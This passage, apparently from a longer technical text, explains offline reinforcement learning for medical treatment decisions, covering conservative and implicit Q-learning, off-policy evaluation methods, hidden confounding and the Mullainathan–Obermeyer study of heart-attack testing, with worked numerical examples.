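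When treatment involves a series of decisions, the update then carries that forecast back to every earlier state from which patients can reach this one. This raises the estimates for those earlier states, and the policy chooses treatments that lead patients toward the state with the overrated treatment.

Some treatments never appear in the records for a given state. If the program keeps a separate estimate for each combination of state and treatment, the estimates for those treatments stay at their initial values. A neural network instead extrapolates from other patients and treatments, and its estimates can be far off. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program soon corrects the error by trying the overrated action and getting a poor result. A program that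 has only old records can't try the action, so it never gets that result.

Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulated hopping robot to show how serious the problem is. One program learned by controlling the robot, while another learned from the same data without controlling it. The second program performed much worse in every trial. When they trained the second kind of program on a million steps recorded from an expert controller, it quickly began choosing actions the expert didn't use, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

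The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained on sepsis data tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway, so the program gave aggressive treatment a low estimated value. The data included hardly any such patients who were treated less aggressively, and the program rated that untested option higher.

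Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting trade-off in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Imitating clinicians keeps a policy close to the evidence in the records but ignores outcomes, while maximising estimated outcomes moves it toward treatments whose effects can't be checked against the records. Fujimoto and colleagues' own solution, batch-constrained Q-learning, maximises estimated value only over actions similar to those in the data. Two later methods have become standard alternatives to it.

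### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the records. In its most common form, the training program looks for the *Q* that minimises

α × mean[log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*ᶜ)] + ½ × mean[(*Q*(*s*, *a*ᶜ) − target)²]

where *a*ᶜ is the action clinicians took, the sum runs over all possible actions, and the target is *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), as before. With α at zero, this is ordinary Q-learning.

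The log of the sum behaves like a smoothed maximum, so minimizing it pushes down the highest estimates. Subtracting *Q*(*s*, *a*ᶜ) pushes the estimates for clinicians' actions back up. The two effects offset each other for common actions, but rare actions get little upward push.

For a single decision, a little calculus gives the estimates that minimise this expression:

*Q*(*a*) = recorded average − α × [π(*a*)/*p*(*a*) − 1]

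Here *p*(*a*) is the share of patients who received action *a*, and π(*a*) is the share who would receive it if the model chose actions with probability proportional to exp *Q*. The penalty is large when the model would choose an action much more often than doctors did.

Treatment B has the higher recorded survival, but only 30 of the 100 patients received it. With α at 0.1, the estimates become 0.829 for A and 0.833 for B, so the model still recommends B. With α at 0.2, they become 0.852 for A and 0.779 for B, so the model recommends A, even though the records are the same. Developers choose α, and a larger value brings the policy closer to what clinicians already do.

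The penalised estimate for A is above its recorded 80%, even though the method is called conservative. Kumar and colleagues point out that the method's estimates for individual common actions can be too high. They proved that if α is large enough and the penalty targets the policy being evaluated, the average estimate over the actions that policy would choose is, with high probability, no higher than the policy's true value. The α needed shrinks as the data grows. In their tests, mostly on simulated robots and games, the method often scored two to five times as high as earlier ones.

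### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids the problem by never computing the value of an action that is missing from the data. The method replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a separate estimate, *V*(*s*), of how well patients in state *s* do under the better treatments among those doctors gave them.

To find *V*(*s*), the program minimises a lopsided squared error over the recorded actions. With *u* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), the error for each row is

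τ*u*² if *u* is positive, and (1 − τ)*u*² if it is negative

At τ = 0.5, the loss weights underestimates and overestimates equally, so *V* is the average value of the recorded treatments. As τ approaches 1, the loss gives far more weight to falling below a good treatment's value than to exceeding a poor one's, so *V* rises toward the value of the best recorded treatment.

For the 100 patients, 70 have a *Q* of 0.8 and 30 have a *Q* of 0.9:

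| τ | *V* when 30 of 100 received B | *V* when 1 of 100 received B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| 0.7 | 0.850 | 0.802 |
| 0.9 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| 0.99 | 0.898 | 0.850 |

The last column shows that if only one patient had received B, its apparent advantage would hardly affect *V* unless τ were very close to 1. This helps prevent the model from overrating rare treatments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and guarding against noise in small samples.

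The program then updates *Q* toward *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) using an ordinary squared error. A patient can do well through luck, so this separate step averages over outcomes before the program favours the better treatments. If the program applied the lopsided error directly to whether patients lived or died, it would give survivals more weight than deaths. At τ = 0.9, it would estimate treatment A's 80% survival rate as 97%.

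The last stage turns the values into a policy by weighted imitation, in which each recorded action counts in proportion to exp[β(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))]. At β = 0 this is plain behaviour cloning, and the model gives B a probability of 30%. The probability rises to 54% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 50. Developers can therefore use two settings, τ and β, to control how far the policy moves from clinicians' practice.

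Both methods make a learned policy less likely to recommend a treatment because of an extrapolated value, but neither adds information about treatments that doctors seldom used. Developers have to evaluate the policy separately to find out whether it is better than current practice.

### Scoring a policy on old records

The model's own *Q*-values are a poor guide to how well its policy will perform, because training has already selected the actions with the highest estimates. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared these values with a separate evaluation in a Korean stroke registry. Over about 450 training runs, the *Q*-values were 5 to 131 times as large as the separate estimates.

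Off-policy evaluation therefore starts from a finished policy and a set of patients. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) stress that these patients should not be the ones used to learn the policy. Otherwise, good outcomes that occurred by chance and shaped the policy also raise its score.

Importance sampling, the method Matsson and colleagues used, multiplies each patient's outcome by a weight and averages the results. The weight is the probability of the patient's recorded treatments under the new policy divided by their probability under clinicians' practice. For the policy "always B", each of the 30 patients who received B has a weight of 1/0.3, or 3.33, and the others have a weight of zero. Of those 30 patients, 27 survived, so the estimated survival rate is 27 × 3.33/100 = 90%. The average is taken over all 100 patients, but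 only the 30 who received B provide information about survival under this policy.

The two-decision example shows why the weights matter. The learned policy was to give D and add the rescue drug if the patient got worse. Of the 400 patients, 140 received exactly that care, and 130 of them (93%) survived. This rate overestimates survival under the policy because the 140 include everyone who got better after D but only a quarter of those who got worse. Importance sampling gives a weight of 2 to those who got better after D and 8 to those who got worse and received the rescue drug. The estimate is then (2 × 114 + 8 × 16)/400 = 89%, the same as the Q-learning estimate.

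In practice, developers have to estimate the probabilities of clinicians' choices, and small errors can produce impossible results. If they estimate the probability of B as 0.25 instead of 0.3, each weight becomes 4 and the survival estimate for "always B" becomes 108%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives (27 × 4)/(30 × 4), or 90% again.

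The weighted form is much steadier but biased. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) explains that with only one patient the weights cancel, so the expected estimate is the value of the clinicians' policy, regardless of which policy the developers are testing. The estimate approaches the correct value as the number of patients grows.

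### How many patients count

If a policy matches clinicians with probability 0.3 at each of five decisions, the chance of matching all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. About 2 of 1,000 patients remain usable, each with a weight of more than 400. If those two patients have equal weights, the weighted estimate of survival can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The effective sample size, which Matsson and colleagues reported for each of their policies, measures this loss. Its formula is

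(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of matching patients if all the weights above zero are equal, and is lower if they are unequal. For the 140 matching patients in the two-decision example, it is 400²/1,760, or about 91.

The effective sample size can fall severely even with few decisions. Rhee's stroke model had two decisions and six treatment options, but doctors had chosen the most common option 35 times as often as the least common. The effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21% of the 44,894 patients.

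Of the 3,855 sepsis patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of only 25 had received all the treatments that the learned policy recommended, compared with 167 for a policy that always took doctors' most common choice. The patients who matched the learned policy also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short stay has fewer decisions on which to disagree.

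This can make a dangerous policy look excellent. Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted form of importance sampling to score a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and it appeared to outperform every other policy, including the doctors'. The only patients whose care matched the policy had needed neither treatment, and most were at low risk.

Like Matsson and colleagues, they suggest policies that allow several treatments in each state, so that more patients will have received a treatment the policy allows. They also advise staying close to what doctors already do, which makes the estimate more reliable but limits how much the policy can differ from current practice.

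Some studies have used a simpler check, plotting patients' death rates against the difference between the dose they received and the dose the model recommended. If deaths are lowest where the difference is zero, the model appears to be right. Gottesman and colleagues got nearly the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were small, so a large difference mainly identified the sickest patients.

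### Estimates that use a model of the patients

Another way to score a policy is to build a simulated patient from the records. Developers estimate how likely each next state is after each treatment, then run the policy in the simulation and count the results. These model-based estimates vary little from one sample of patients to another because every row of the records helps build the simulation. But any error in the simulation becomes an error in the score, and Jiang and Li note that the size of this error is generally hard to determine from the data.

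In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, the error made the learned policy look better than it was. Using rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, they calculated a value of about 30 for the doctors' results. If every patient had survived a stay of average length, the value would have been about 50. The learned policy's simulated value was about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

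Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's value without a full simulation. It works like Q-learning, except that the update uses the value of the action the tested policy would choose instead of the maximum over all actions. This removes the step that favors overestimated values. Rhee compared this method's estimates with the models' own values. The method still extrapolates if the policy chooses treatments that are rare in the records.

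Doubly robust estimates combine a model with importance sampling. For one decision, the estimate for each patient is

predicted outcome under the policy + weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome with the treatment received)

Suppose a model wrongly predicts 95% survival with B, so the uncorrected estimate for "always B" is 95%. The correction adds up the weighted prediction errors of the 30 patients who received B and divides by all 100 patients: 3.33 × (27 − 28.5)/100 = −0.05. This lowers the estimate to the correct 90%. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 90% but the weights are wrong. The prediction errors add up to zero, so the estimate stays at 90% whatever the weight. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right.

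Jiang and Li apply the same correction at each step in a series of decisions, and Thomas and Brunskill developed a version with weighted importance sampling. If the model is good, the weights magnify only small errors, so the estimate is steadier. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that doubly robust estimates still depend on the effective sample size. If very few patients received the treatments the policy would choose, there is little data with which to correct the model.

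In Gottesman and colleagues' comparison, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors' when evaluated with the weighted doubly robust method. This advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without a model, which suggests that the model had overestimated how well the learned policy would do.

Researchers now often report estimates from several methods because each method fails differently. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) gives model-based, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust estimates for each policy. Pei and colleagues use a doubly robust estimate and check it with fitted Q-evaluation. Disagreement between methods is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because, as Zhao notes, the methods share assumptions and can all be wrong together.

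### Intervals for treatments that doctors rarely gave

All these methods return a single number even when the records contain almost no data on some of the treatments a policy recommends. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) proposes reporting an interval instead.

They studied ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulation that other researchers built from intensive care records. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Its builders estimated the effect of a treatment in a given state only if doctors had given it there more than 20 times, which was true of 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment. For the remaining 87%, the default assumption is that the treatment works like the average of the well-recorded treatments for that state. Under an alternative setting, the assumption is that the patient dies.

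The choice between these two assumptions can determine the result. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78.0% under the default assumption, almost the same as the clinicians' 78.2%. If rare treatments are assumed to be fatal, the random policy's rate falls to 0.8%. The clinicians' rate falls to 41.6%, because nearly half of their simulated patients receive at least one rare treatment.

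Alif and colleagues use the fatal assumption as the lower end of the interval, since nothing can be worse than death. They offer two upper ends. The default setting gives one, which is valid if rare treatments have "no hidden benefit", meaning they are no better than the average of the usual ones. The other doesn't need that assumption and supposes that every patient given a rare treatment survives.

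| Policy | Lower end | Upper end if no hidden benefit | Upper end with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, well-recorded treatments only | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, any treatment | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 78.0% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
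| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

One policy is certain to beat another in the simulation only if the lower end of its range is above the upper end of the other's. Batch-constrained Q-learning with well-recorded treatments is certain to beat implicit Q-learning without any assumption about rare treatments, because its lower end is 80.3% and implicit Q-learning's upper end is 79.5%. It isn't certain to beat the clinicians, whose upper end is 89.2%.

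In the two-decision example, the extra assumption could lead to the wrong choice. Suppose no doctor had ever added the rescue drug after D. Survival with D followed by the rescue drug could then be anywhere from 57%, if the drug killed everyone who received it, to 97%, if it saved them all. Assuming that the drug is no better than waiting would lower the upper end to 73%, and C followed by the rescue drug, at 82%, would then seem clearly better. But in the full records, the drug saved 80% of the patients who received it after D, and D was the better start.

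Alif and colleagues compared many pairs of learned policies on ICU-Sepsis. Among the pairs in which at least one policy used rare treatments, the records alone were enough to settle only 6.6% of the comparisons, but this rose to 46.3% when the researchers assumed that rare treatments had no hidden benefit. Half of the conclusions that needed this assumption would fail if rare treatments had just 9% of their largest possible hidden benefit.

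They recommend publishing the interval for every policy, along with the probability that a patient receives at least one rare treatment. They also recommend reporting comparisons that hold without the assumption separately from those that need it. The intervals don't include the error from estimating the effects of common treatments. In a sepsis simulator with known answers, none of 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong when the program had the exact effects of those treatments, but about one in ten was wrong when it had to estimate them from simulated records.

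### The assumption behind every estimate

Every estimate in this section assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that among patients with the same recorded state and earlier treatment, doctors' choices don't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. In the two-decision example, Q-learning uses the 80% survival rate of the 20 patients who received the rescue drug after D to predict how many of the 60 patients whose doctors waited would have survived with the drug. If doctors gave the drug to patients who looked stronger, and nobody recorded that impression, the prediction is too high.

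Importance sampling has the same weakness, because its weights use the probability of each treatment given the recorded state. Doubly robust estimates need only the outcome model or the weights to be right, but both depend on that state, so an unrecorded reason for treatment can make both wrong. Zhao makes the same point about conservative and implicit Q-learning, which limit extrapolation but can't recover a treatment effect that the data don't identify.

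Schulte and colleagues note that nobody can use ordinary records to verify the assumption of no hidden confounding. Alif and colleagues could measure the error that hidden confounding causes because they had a simulator with known answers. When they estimated policies' values without giving the program data on which patients had diabetes, the share of settled comparisons that were wrong rose from 7.5% to 43.7%.

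## When outcome training can exceed expert performance

A model trained on outcomes can do better than the clinicians in its records if these conditions hold, at least approximately:

- Clinicians make mistakes, or differ from one another, in ways that another policy could correct.
- The records show overlap, meaning that similar patients received each of the treatments.
- The records contain clinicians' reasons for their choices, or chance in effect decided who received what.
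- Outcomes are available even for people whom clinicians did not test or treat.
- There are enough patients to tell a real difference from luck.
- The reward measures the benefit that patients need.

A model can improve on clinicians' decisions only where clinicians make mistakes. The remaining conditions determine whether the improvements it finds in old records are real.

### What more data can fix

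Imitation and outcome training benefit differently from a larger dataset. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) calculated how far each method can fall short of the best possible policy. They scaled the reward so that the total for any course of treatment is at most 1. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a shortfall of 0.1 means ten avoidable deaths per 100 patients.

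The answer depends on how well the records cover the best policy's choices. Let *d*\*(*s*, *a*) be the share of the best policy's decisions that consist of giving treatment *a* in state *s*, and let μ(*s*, *a*) be the same share in the records. Then *C*\* is the smallest number for which

*d*\*(*s*, *a*)/μ(*s*, *a*) ≤ *C*\*

in every state and for every treatment. It equals 1 if the records came from the best policy. If the best policy relies on a treatment that doctors never gave, no finite number is large enough and the calculation promises nothing. *C*\* is therefore a measure of overlap that counts only the treatments the best policy would use.

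For imitation, the shortfall is at most about

(*C*\* − 1)*H*/2 + |*S*|*H*ι/*N*

For reinforcement learning that marks down rarely recorded treatments, as conservative Q-learning does, it is at most about

√(*C*\*|*S*|*H*ι/*N*) + *C*\*|*S*|*H*ι/*N*

Here |*S*| is the number of possible states, *N* is the number of rows in the records, and ι is a factor that grows very slowly. *H* is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards count.

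Both parts of the second expression shrink toward zero as *N* grows. The term (*C*\* − 1)*H*/2 doesn't contain *N*, so more data can't reduce it. A larger dataset lets a model copy clinicians more exactly, but it doesn't narrow the gap between clinicians and the best policy. If treatment B were better for the 100 patients, a copy that sampled treatments in the clinicians' proportions would stay seven percentage points behind "always B" even after learning from a million patients.

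Suppose a made-up case has 100 states, an *H* of 20 and a *C*\* of 1.05, with ι and the other constants equal to 1. With 10,000 rows, the limit is 0.70 for imitation and 0.67 for reinforcement learning. With a million rows, it falls to 0.50 for imitation and 0.05 for reinforcement learning. These are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. The limit for imitation applies to a copy that samples from clinicians' choices, not to one that always takes the most common choice.

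If the records come from a perfect expert, *C*\* is 1 and the slower-shrinking term is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that every learning method then faces some problem on which its expected shortfall is at least about |*S*|*H*/*N*. Imitation comes close to that bound. The remaining error arises in states missing from the records, where there are no clinicians' actions or patients' outcomes to learn from, so neither method has an advantage.

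Outcome training can still help when the data is nearly perfect, if only a few decisions matter much. When a robot reaches for an object, many movements will bring its hand close enough, but a careless grip will drop the object. A model trained on rewards can learn which movements are good enough, whereas a model trained to copy an expert has to learn all of the expert's habits, including the arbitrary ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that one form of reinforcement learning has an advantage over copying in a simplified setting with about one critical decision per attempt, provided that the data contained every action in every state often enough. Some medical treatment may be similar, with long periods when any of several doses would work and a few moments when the wrong dose is dangerous.

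Imperfect data can be an advantage. If the expert sometimes strays from the best course, the records show what happens afterwards and how to recover. Kumar and colleagues showed that, with enough coverage of the best policy's actions, the possible shortfall of reinforcement learning grows with √*H*, where *H* is the number of decisions in a sequence, while that of imitation trained on expert data grows with *H*. In three simulated grasping tasks, conservative Q-learning trained on a noisy expert's attempts succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 15% to 33% for imitation trained on an equal number of flawless attempts. For medicine, this means that a model can use variation between doctors to compare treatments, whereas a model that copies the doctors averages that variation away.

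The advantage was less reliable when both methods learned from expert data. Without special tuning, conservative Q-learning beat imitation on only one of 11 robotics and navigation tasks. After tuning that used no further trials, it beat imitation on eight, though some of the margins were smaller than the variation between runs.

These theorems suit robots and games. Kumar and colleagues assume that the state contains everything that affects what happens next and that the recorded reward is the one people care about, but hospital records may not meet either assumption. If doctors acted on unrecorded information, a larger dataset lowers the model's estimated uncertainty without making it more accurate.

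### One unrecorded sign

Suppose the doctors who treated the 100 patients could see at the bedside that some looked well and others looked ill, and that nobody recorded this impression. With the sign added, the survival figures are:

| Patients | Survived with A | Survived with B |
|---|---|---|
| Looked well | 29 of 30 (97%) | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Looked ill | 27 of 40 (68%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| All | 56 of 70 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

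Treatment A did better in both groups, yet B did better overall. Doctors gave B almost entirely to patients who looked well and were likely to survive anyway, while more than half of those who received A looked ill. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

To forecast what would happen if everybody received the same treatment, the survival rates have to be weighted by the number of patients in each group, which is 58 who looked well and 42 who looked ill. Taking the rates as exact gives

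- always B: 0.58 × 26/28 + 0.42 × 1/2 = 75%
- always A: 0.58 × 29/30 + 0.42 × 27/40 = 84%

The outcome-trained model recommends B and forecasts 90% survival. Following it would save about 75 of the next 100 patients, compared with the 83 whom the doctors saved. Always choosing A, the doctors' most common choice, would save about 84. This crudest form of imitation beats both the doctors and the outcome-trained model only because A happened to be the better choice. A model that chose A and B at random in the doctors' proportions, without seeing how patients looked, would save about 82. The doctors did slightly better because they gave B mostly to patients for whom it made little difference.

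No calculation on the recorded columns would reveal the problem, and 10,000 more patients with the same pattern would only reduce the uncertainty around the 90%. Conservative Q-learning with a heavy enough penalty would choose A, but only because A was more common.

Leaving the sign unrecorded also hides a lack of overlap. Only two of the 42 patients who looked ill received B, but the records show only that 30 of all 100 patients did, which looks like adequate experience of both treatments. Those two patients determine 42% of the weight in the forecast for "always B". If B's true survival rate among patients who looked ill could be anything from zero to 100%, the forecast could be anything from 54% to 96%. Recording how each patient looked would have revealed this uncertainty but not resolved it.

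Two of the conditions are hard to meet together. The more completely a record explains why each patient received a treatment, the fewer similar patients it contains who received something else. If the record explained every choice perfectly, there would be no overlap. A useful comparison needs some variation in treatment that comes from factors unrelated to how patients would have fared, such as a doctor's habits, the staff on duty or a coin toss.

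### Heart attack tests at one hospital

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied a decision for which they could check several of these conditions. Emergency doctors have to decide which patients to test for a new blockage in the heart's arteries, which is what "heart attack" usually means. A missed blockage can kill, but its symptoms overlap with those of acid reflux and muscle strain. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and injects dye. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke. A stress test is cheaper and monitors the heart while making it work harder.

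The data covered 246,265 visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. They excluded patients aged 80 or over and others unlikely to benefit from invasive treatment. Doctors ordered one of the two tests after 2.9% of visits. Of the patients they tested, 14.6% went on to have the blockage opened with a stent, a small metal tube, or bypassed by surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted these patients' tests as positive.

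They then trained a model on tested patients to predict a positive result from 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit, such as age, main symptom and earlier laboratory results. The table shows outcomes for patients held out of the training data, with tested patients divided into fifths by predicted risk. The last column gives the share of all patients in each risk range whom doctors tested.

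| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life saved | Patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which health economists would usually accept. But about 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for good value, and the model could identify these wasteful tests in advance. The cost figures are based on trial evidence that prompt treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by about a quarter, but the conclusion held under a wide range of other assumptions.

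The evidence of over-testing is fairly direct, because doctors tested these patients and the results came back negative. The last column suggests that doctors also under-test, since they left more than 60% of the highest-risk patients untested. If both mistakes are real, money can't be the whole explanation. A doctor who earns more by testing will test patients whose risk is too low to justify it, but has no reason to skip those at the highest risk, so making both mistakes requires misjudging who is at risk.

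Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs of how doctors misjudge risk. They built risk models of increasing complexity and compared each with doctors' decisions and with test results. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors would test, but the model that best predicted the results used 224. Doctors used most of the 49 sensibly but neglected many others that were individually weak but informative together. They also gave too much weight to chest pain. Patients who complained of it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk.

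A model trained to copy these doctors would learn to overrate chest pain and overlook old laboratory results. The department's decisions as a whole show this pattern, so using the doctors' most common choice would preserve it. In *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, Obermeyer calls automation an unambitious goal because it "replicates all the problems in human judgment".

### Patients whom nobody tested

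A test result exists only if a doctor orders the test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because doctors' decisions select which patients have a known result. A model trained only on tested patients has no results for the rest, and its predictions for them will be wrong if doctors had good reasons not to test them.

In this hospital the guesses were very wrong. The patients kept out of training had 266 positive tests. The model's predictions implied that if doctors had also tested the high-risk patients they skipped, 2,738 more tests would have been positive. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered that implausible and looked for information the doctors had and the model lacked.

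One source of information missing from the main model was the electrocardiogram, a quick, inexpensive tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The model did not use tracings because many patients never had one. For patients who did, Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a second model that also used the tracing. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for all of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. Doctors had evidently seen something reassuring in many of these cases. The tracing is a real example of the unrecorded sign in the invented example. The second model still lacked other things a doctor can observe, such as the patient's appearance and manner of speaking.

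Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the first model only to pick out groups of patients, and then looked at what had happened to them. A developer who trusted the model's predictions would have concluded that doctors were missing an enormous number of heart attacks. For untested patients, the researchers counted deaths, which come from a national register, and serious heart problems within 30 days. The count of heart problems includes only people who returned to the same group of hospitals, so it is probably too low.

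Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% died or had a serious heart problem, which is below the 2% risk at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. The rate was 15.6% in the highest of ten risk groups, which contained only 0.15% of the untested patients, and 6.8% in the next group, which contained 0.75%. Doctors had used information the model lacked when choosing whom to test, so most untested patients were at lower risk than the model predicted, but this information did not account for all of the predicted risk.

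Another explanation is that doctors recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for invasive treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested this by looking for patients whom doctors did not seem to have suspected of having a blockage. Anyone suspected of having one should have an electrocardiogram, even if a stent is out of the question, because the result guides drug treatment and monitoring. In the highest-risk quarter, 19% of patients had neither a heart attack test nor an electrocardiogram. Of these, 4.3% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days. That is lower than the 7.5% among all untested patients at this level of risk, so doctors' judgement about who could benefit does explain some of the decisions not to test, but it is still more than twice the guideline threshold.

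### When the shift decides

High rates of later health problems show that the patients were at risk, but not that a test would have helped them. To find out whether testing helped, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared similar patients whose chance of a test differed for a reason unrelated to their health: which staff were on duty.

The nurses who first assess patients differ in what they notice and pass on to doctors. Two similar people who arrive at the same hour on the same weekday, a week apart, can therefore face different chances of a test. The study measured each shift's tendency by the share of its other patients who had a test, leaving out the patient in question. It then fitted, in simplified form,

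death within a year = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*m* + β₃(*T* × *m*) + adjustments for time

where *T* is the shift's testing rate and *m* is the patient's predicted risk. The coefficient β₃ shows whether a shift that tests more is better for high-risk patients in particular.

Across 123,289 first visits, arriving on a shift that tested more had no detectable effect on deaths on average, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have concluded that extra tests were useless. But β₃ was −0.43, with a standard error of 0.20. In the highest-risk fifth, patients who arrived on the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the shifts that tested least, a reduction of about a third.

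The comparison is trustworthy if the shifts received similar patients and affected deaths only through testing. Patients' age, sex, income and risk factors did not differ detectably between shifts that tested more and shifts that tested less, and the difference in predicted risk was tiny. The second condition is harder to establish, because observant nurses may also help very sick patients in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that generally better care should also have helped lower-risk patients, but those patients did no better on shifts that tested more.

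The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. By one of their calculations, the highest-risk patients who arrived on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of a test on the shifts that tested most and a 16.8% chance on those that tested least. If those roughly three extra tests per 100 patients explained the whole difference in deaths, nearly every extra test would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. A second calculation, which captures more of the variation between shifts, puts the rates at 32.3% and 5.8%. That would mean about ten extra tests for each death prevented.

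The same figures show that differences in how much doctors tested did not match patients' needs. On shifts that tested little, the testing rate was lower for everyone, falling from 3.0% to 0.4% among the lowest-risk patients and from 32.3% to 5.8% among the highest-risk. Training a model to imitate those shifts would have saved money but missed more heart attacks.

A check of 4.4 million emergency visits by people on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, found the same two errors. About 53% of tests were poor value, and for every 100 patients tested, at least 18 others should have been tested but weren't. This evidence is weaker because the insurance records contain no tracings or information about shifts.

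Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study is good evidence that outcomes can expose mistakes that doctors share. It doesn't justify letting a model overrule doctors whenever the two disagree, because the model was wrong about most of the untested patients it flagged. The shift comparison also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would test, because overlap is missing there. Nobody in the study used the model to choose tests, but in a simulation that Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe as very conservative, choosing tests better would reduce the total number by 47%, and 29% of the worthwhile tests would go to patients whom doctors now leave untested.

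### Simulated diseases with known answers

In a simulation, researchers can let a learned policy treat new patients and measure the outcomes. They can also design the simulation to meet some of the conditions and see whether learning then succeeds. *EpiCare*, by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, simulates patients with invented diseases. Each patient has a hidden disease state that changes over time and produces symptoms, and different states can produce the same symptoms. At each visit, the policy receives the patient's symptoms and history and selects one of 16 treatments. Visits continue until the patient recovers or time runs out.

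The training data simulate a clinical trial that assigns treatments at random at every visit, with better treatments somewhat more likely, so there is no hidden confounding. The full dataset for each disease holds 131,072 patients, far more than most trials could recruit. For comparison, Hargrave and colleagues wrote a simulated doctor that can't see the hidden state but knows how well each treatment works on average, adjusts to each patient's response and avoids treatments that would worsen a severe symptom.

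*Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the average scores over eight such diseases. Recovery adds 64 points, a serious adverse event subtracts 64, and each treatment subtracts between one and four.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 54.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 54.1 |
| Q-learning with a neural network and no special caution | 52.9 |
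| TD3+BC, which mixes reinforcement learning with imitation | 35.0 |
| Simulated doctor | 29.9 |
| Imitation | 15.7 |
| AWAC | 11.1 |
| EDAC | 7.6 |
| Random treatment | −3.9 |

Three forms of Q-learning each beat the simulated doctor by a wide margin on all eight diseases, as they should when the conditions hold. Ordinary Q-learning did almost as well as the cautious versions, probably because the trial data included every treatment often enough to correct overestimates.

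Favourable data don't guarantee a good policy if the learning method is a poor match for the problem. AWAC and EDAC had the same data and reward, but they did worse than both the doctor and plain imitation. Both train one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them, an approach that tends to suit continuous actions better than a short list of treatments. EDAC's scores ranged from 32 on one disease to −27 on another, where random treatment scored −5.

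The imitation model, which scored low, copied the trial's partly random assignments because those were the decisions in its data. A model that copied the simulated doctor would presumably have scored closer to 30, so the table overstates how much outcome training would gain over imitation of competent clinicians. The comparison is still useful, because studies often leave out simple policies and imitation, as Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) complain in *Position*, a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment.

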